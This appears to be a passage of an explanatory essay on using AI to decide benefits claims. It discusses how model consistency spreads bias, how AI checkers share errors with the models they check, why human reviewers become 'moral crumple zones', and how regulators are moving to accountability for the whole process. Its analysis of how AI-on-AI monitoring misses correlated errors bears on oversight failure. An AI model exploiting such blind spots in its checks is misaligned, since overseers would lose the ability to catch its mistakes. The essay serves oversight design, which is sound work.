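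A model's consistency can make a bias worse for the people it affects. Among 20 officers, some will be too strict with a certain type of claimant and others too lenient, and a claimant who loses may get a different officer on appeal. If the agency replaces all 20 with one model that is slightly too strict with these claimants, they all face the same bias, and an appeal to the same model is unlikely to help.

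When the law leaves a decision open, the choice of model can greatly affect the outcome. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal and compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. The systems were asked what to do, not what the law says, so neither answer is a legal mistake. But an agency that used a model to choose between a warning and a fine could change its penalty policy by changing supplier, without anyone deciding to.

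### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An agency might use one AI to check another and have people review only the cases where the two AIs disagree. This works well only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. It also finds that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so a better checker may add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

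Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in a group of ten language models used as judges. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. That sounds harmless, but it left the ten models with about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result:

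10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The effect on a single check is easy to work out. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 files, and each is wrong about 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 of the files, or 10 in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.21, the share is

0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.029,

or 29 files in 1,000. Nearly three times as many mistakes get past the checker, and no disagreement alerts a person to any of them. The figure of 0.21 comes from other tasks, so an agency's own could be higher or lower.

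Adding more models does not reliably fix the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model outperformed the whole panel because the majority vote diluted its answers with redundant votes from weaker models. Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised "decision model". Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters who set the right answers disagreed with one another.

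Shared errors are a smaller problem for the fraud flag with the score of 91, because a language model that reads the whole file should notice the later declaration as easily as an officer would. The second check protects the claimant because it uses different information, so a person who looks only at the score and the payroll data does not provide that protection.

People can make the same errors as the machine too, especially if they see its score before they record their own finding. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. Seeded cases could be used in the same way to find the mistakes that a model and an officer share.

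### Blame without power

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has a different objection, that human review can be unfair to the reviewer. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation that built or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

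A benefits officer could easily be held responsible for a decision she had little control over. Suppose her manager expects her to review 200 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. She confirms an incorrect AI flag, a family loses its income, and the agency tells the press that a trained member of staff made the decision. That is true, but somebody else chose the AI, set the target and decided what she would see on the screen. Green similarly argues that oversight rules allow vendors and agencies to shift accountability onto low-level staff.

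The argument that a person must decide so that someone is answerable is weaker when the officer can't realistically reject a flag. The claimant can then complain about a named officer, but that officer had no realistic way to prevent the mistake.

### Accountability for the whole process

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported warnings from some financial regulators that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The regulators wanted financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as the institutions would have done before they had AI.

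AI agents carry out chains of actions by themselves. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything these agents do, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. Seers (2026) described the speech for Reuters as a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that its existing frameworks were sufficient.

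The volume of decisions makes her case persuasive. An agent that made one decision a second would make 28,800 in eight hours, and a person who spent a minute checking each would need 60 eight-hour days. It is better to hold senior managers responsible for the limits on the agent, the tests it had to pass and the means of stopping it. Senior managers can also change the system, which a reviewer usually can't.

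But the regulators still support human review. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), puts boards and senior managers in charge of the overall approach and calls for clear responsibilities throughout the organisation. The paper's 12 non-binding practices include human oversight suited to the risk and autonomy of each use. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, still wants human oversight within everyday work.

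In examples of good and poor practice published in October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called for human oversight and for senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). *AI In Financial Services* also cites a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, in which 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. So for now, many of these firms have someone to hold responsible for the individual decision.

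Making senior managers responsible does not define what they must do. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece in Investment Week, Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A manager who doesn't know the standard may just add another signature to each file, which would bring back the problem.

A benefits agency also can't completely copy the banks' approach. Its reviewers handle far fewer decisions than a trading agent, so it can't as easily claim that individual review is impossible. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment and compensate the customer, but an agency can't undo a month that a family spent without food money. A board might also be satisfied with a system that is right 99 times in 100, even though nobody has read the good declaration in the hundredth claimant's file.

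The officer and the head of the agency can each answer for what they control. The officer should answer for whether she read the declaration and applied the 30-day limit. The head should answer for the choice of AI, the caseload, and whether tests show that reviewers catch the AI's errors in every group of claimants. If the officer had no time to open the declaration, the people who set her target are responsible for the failure.
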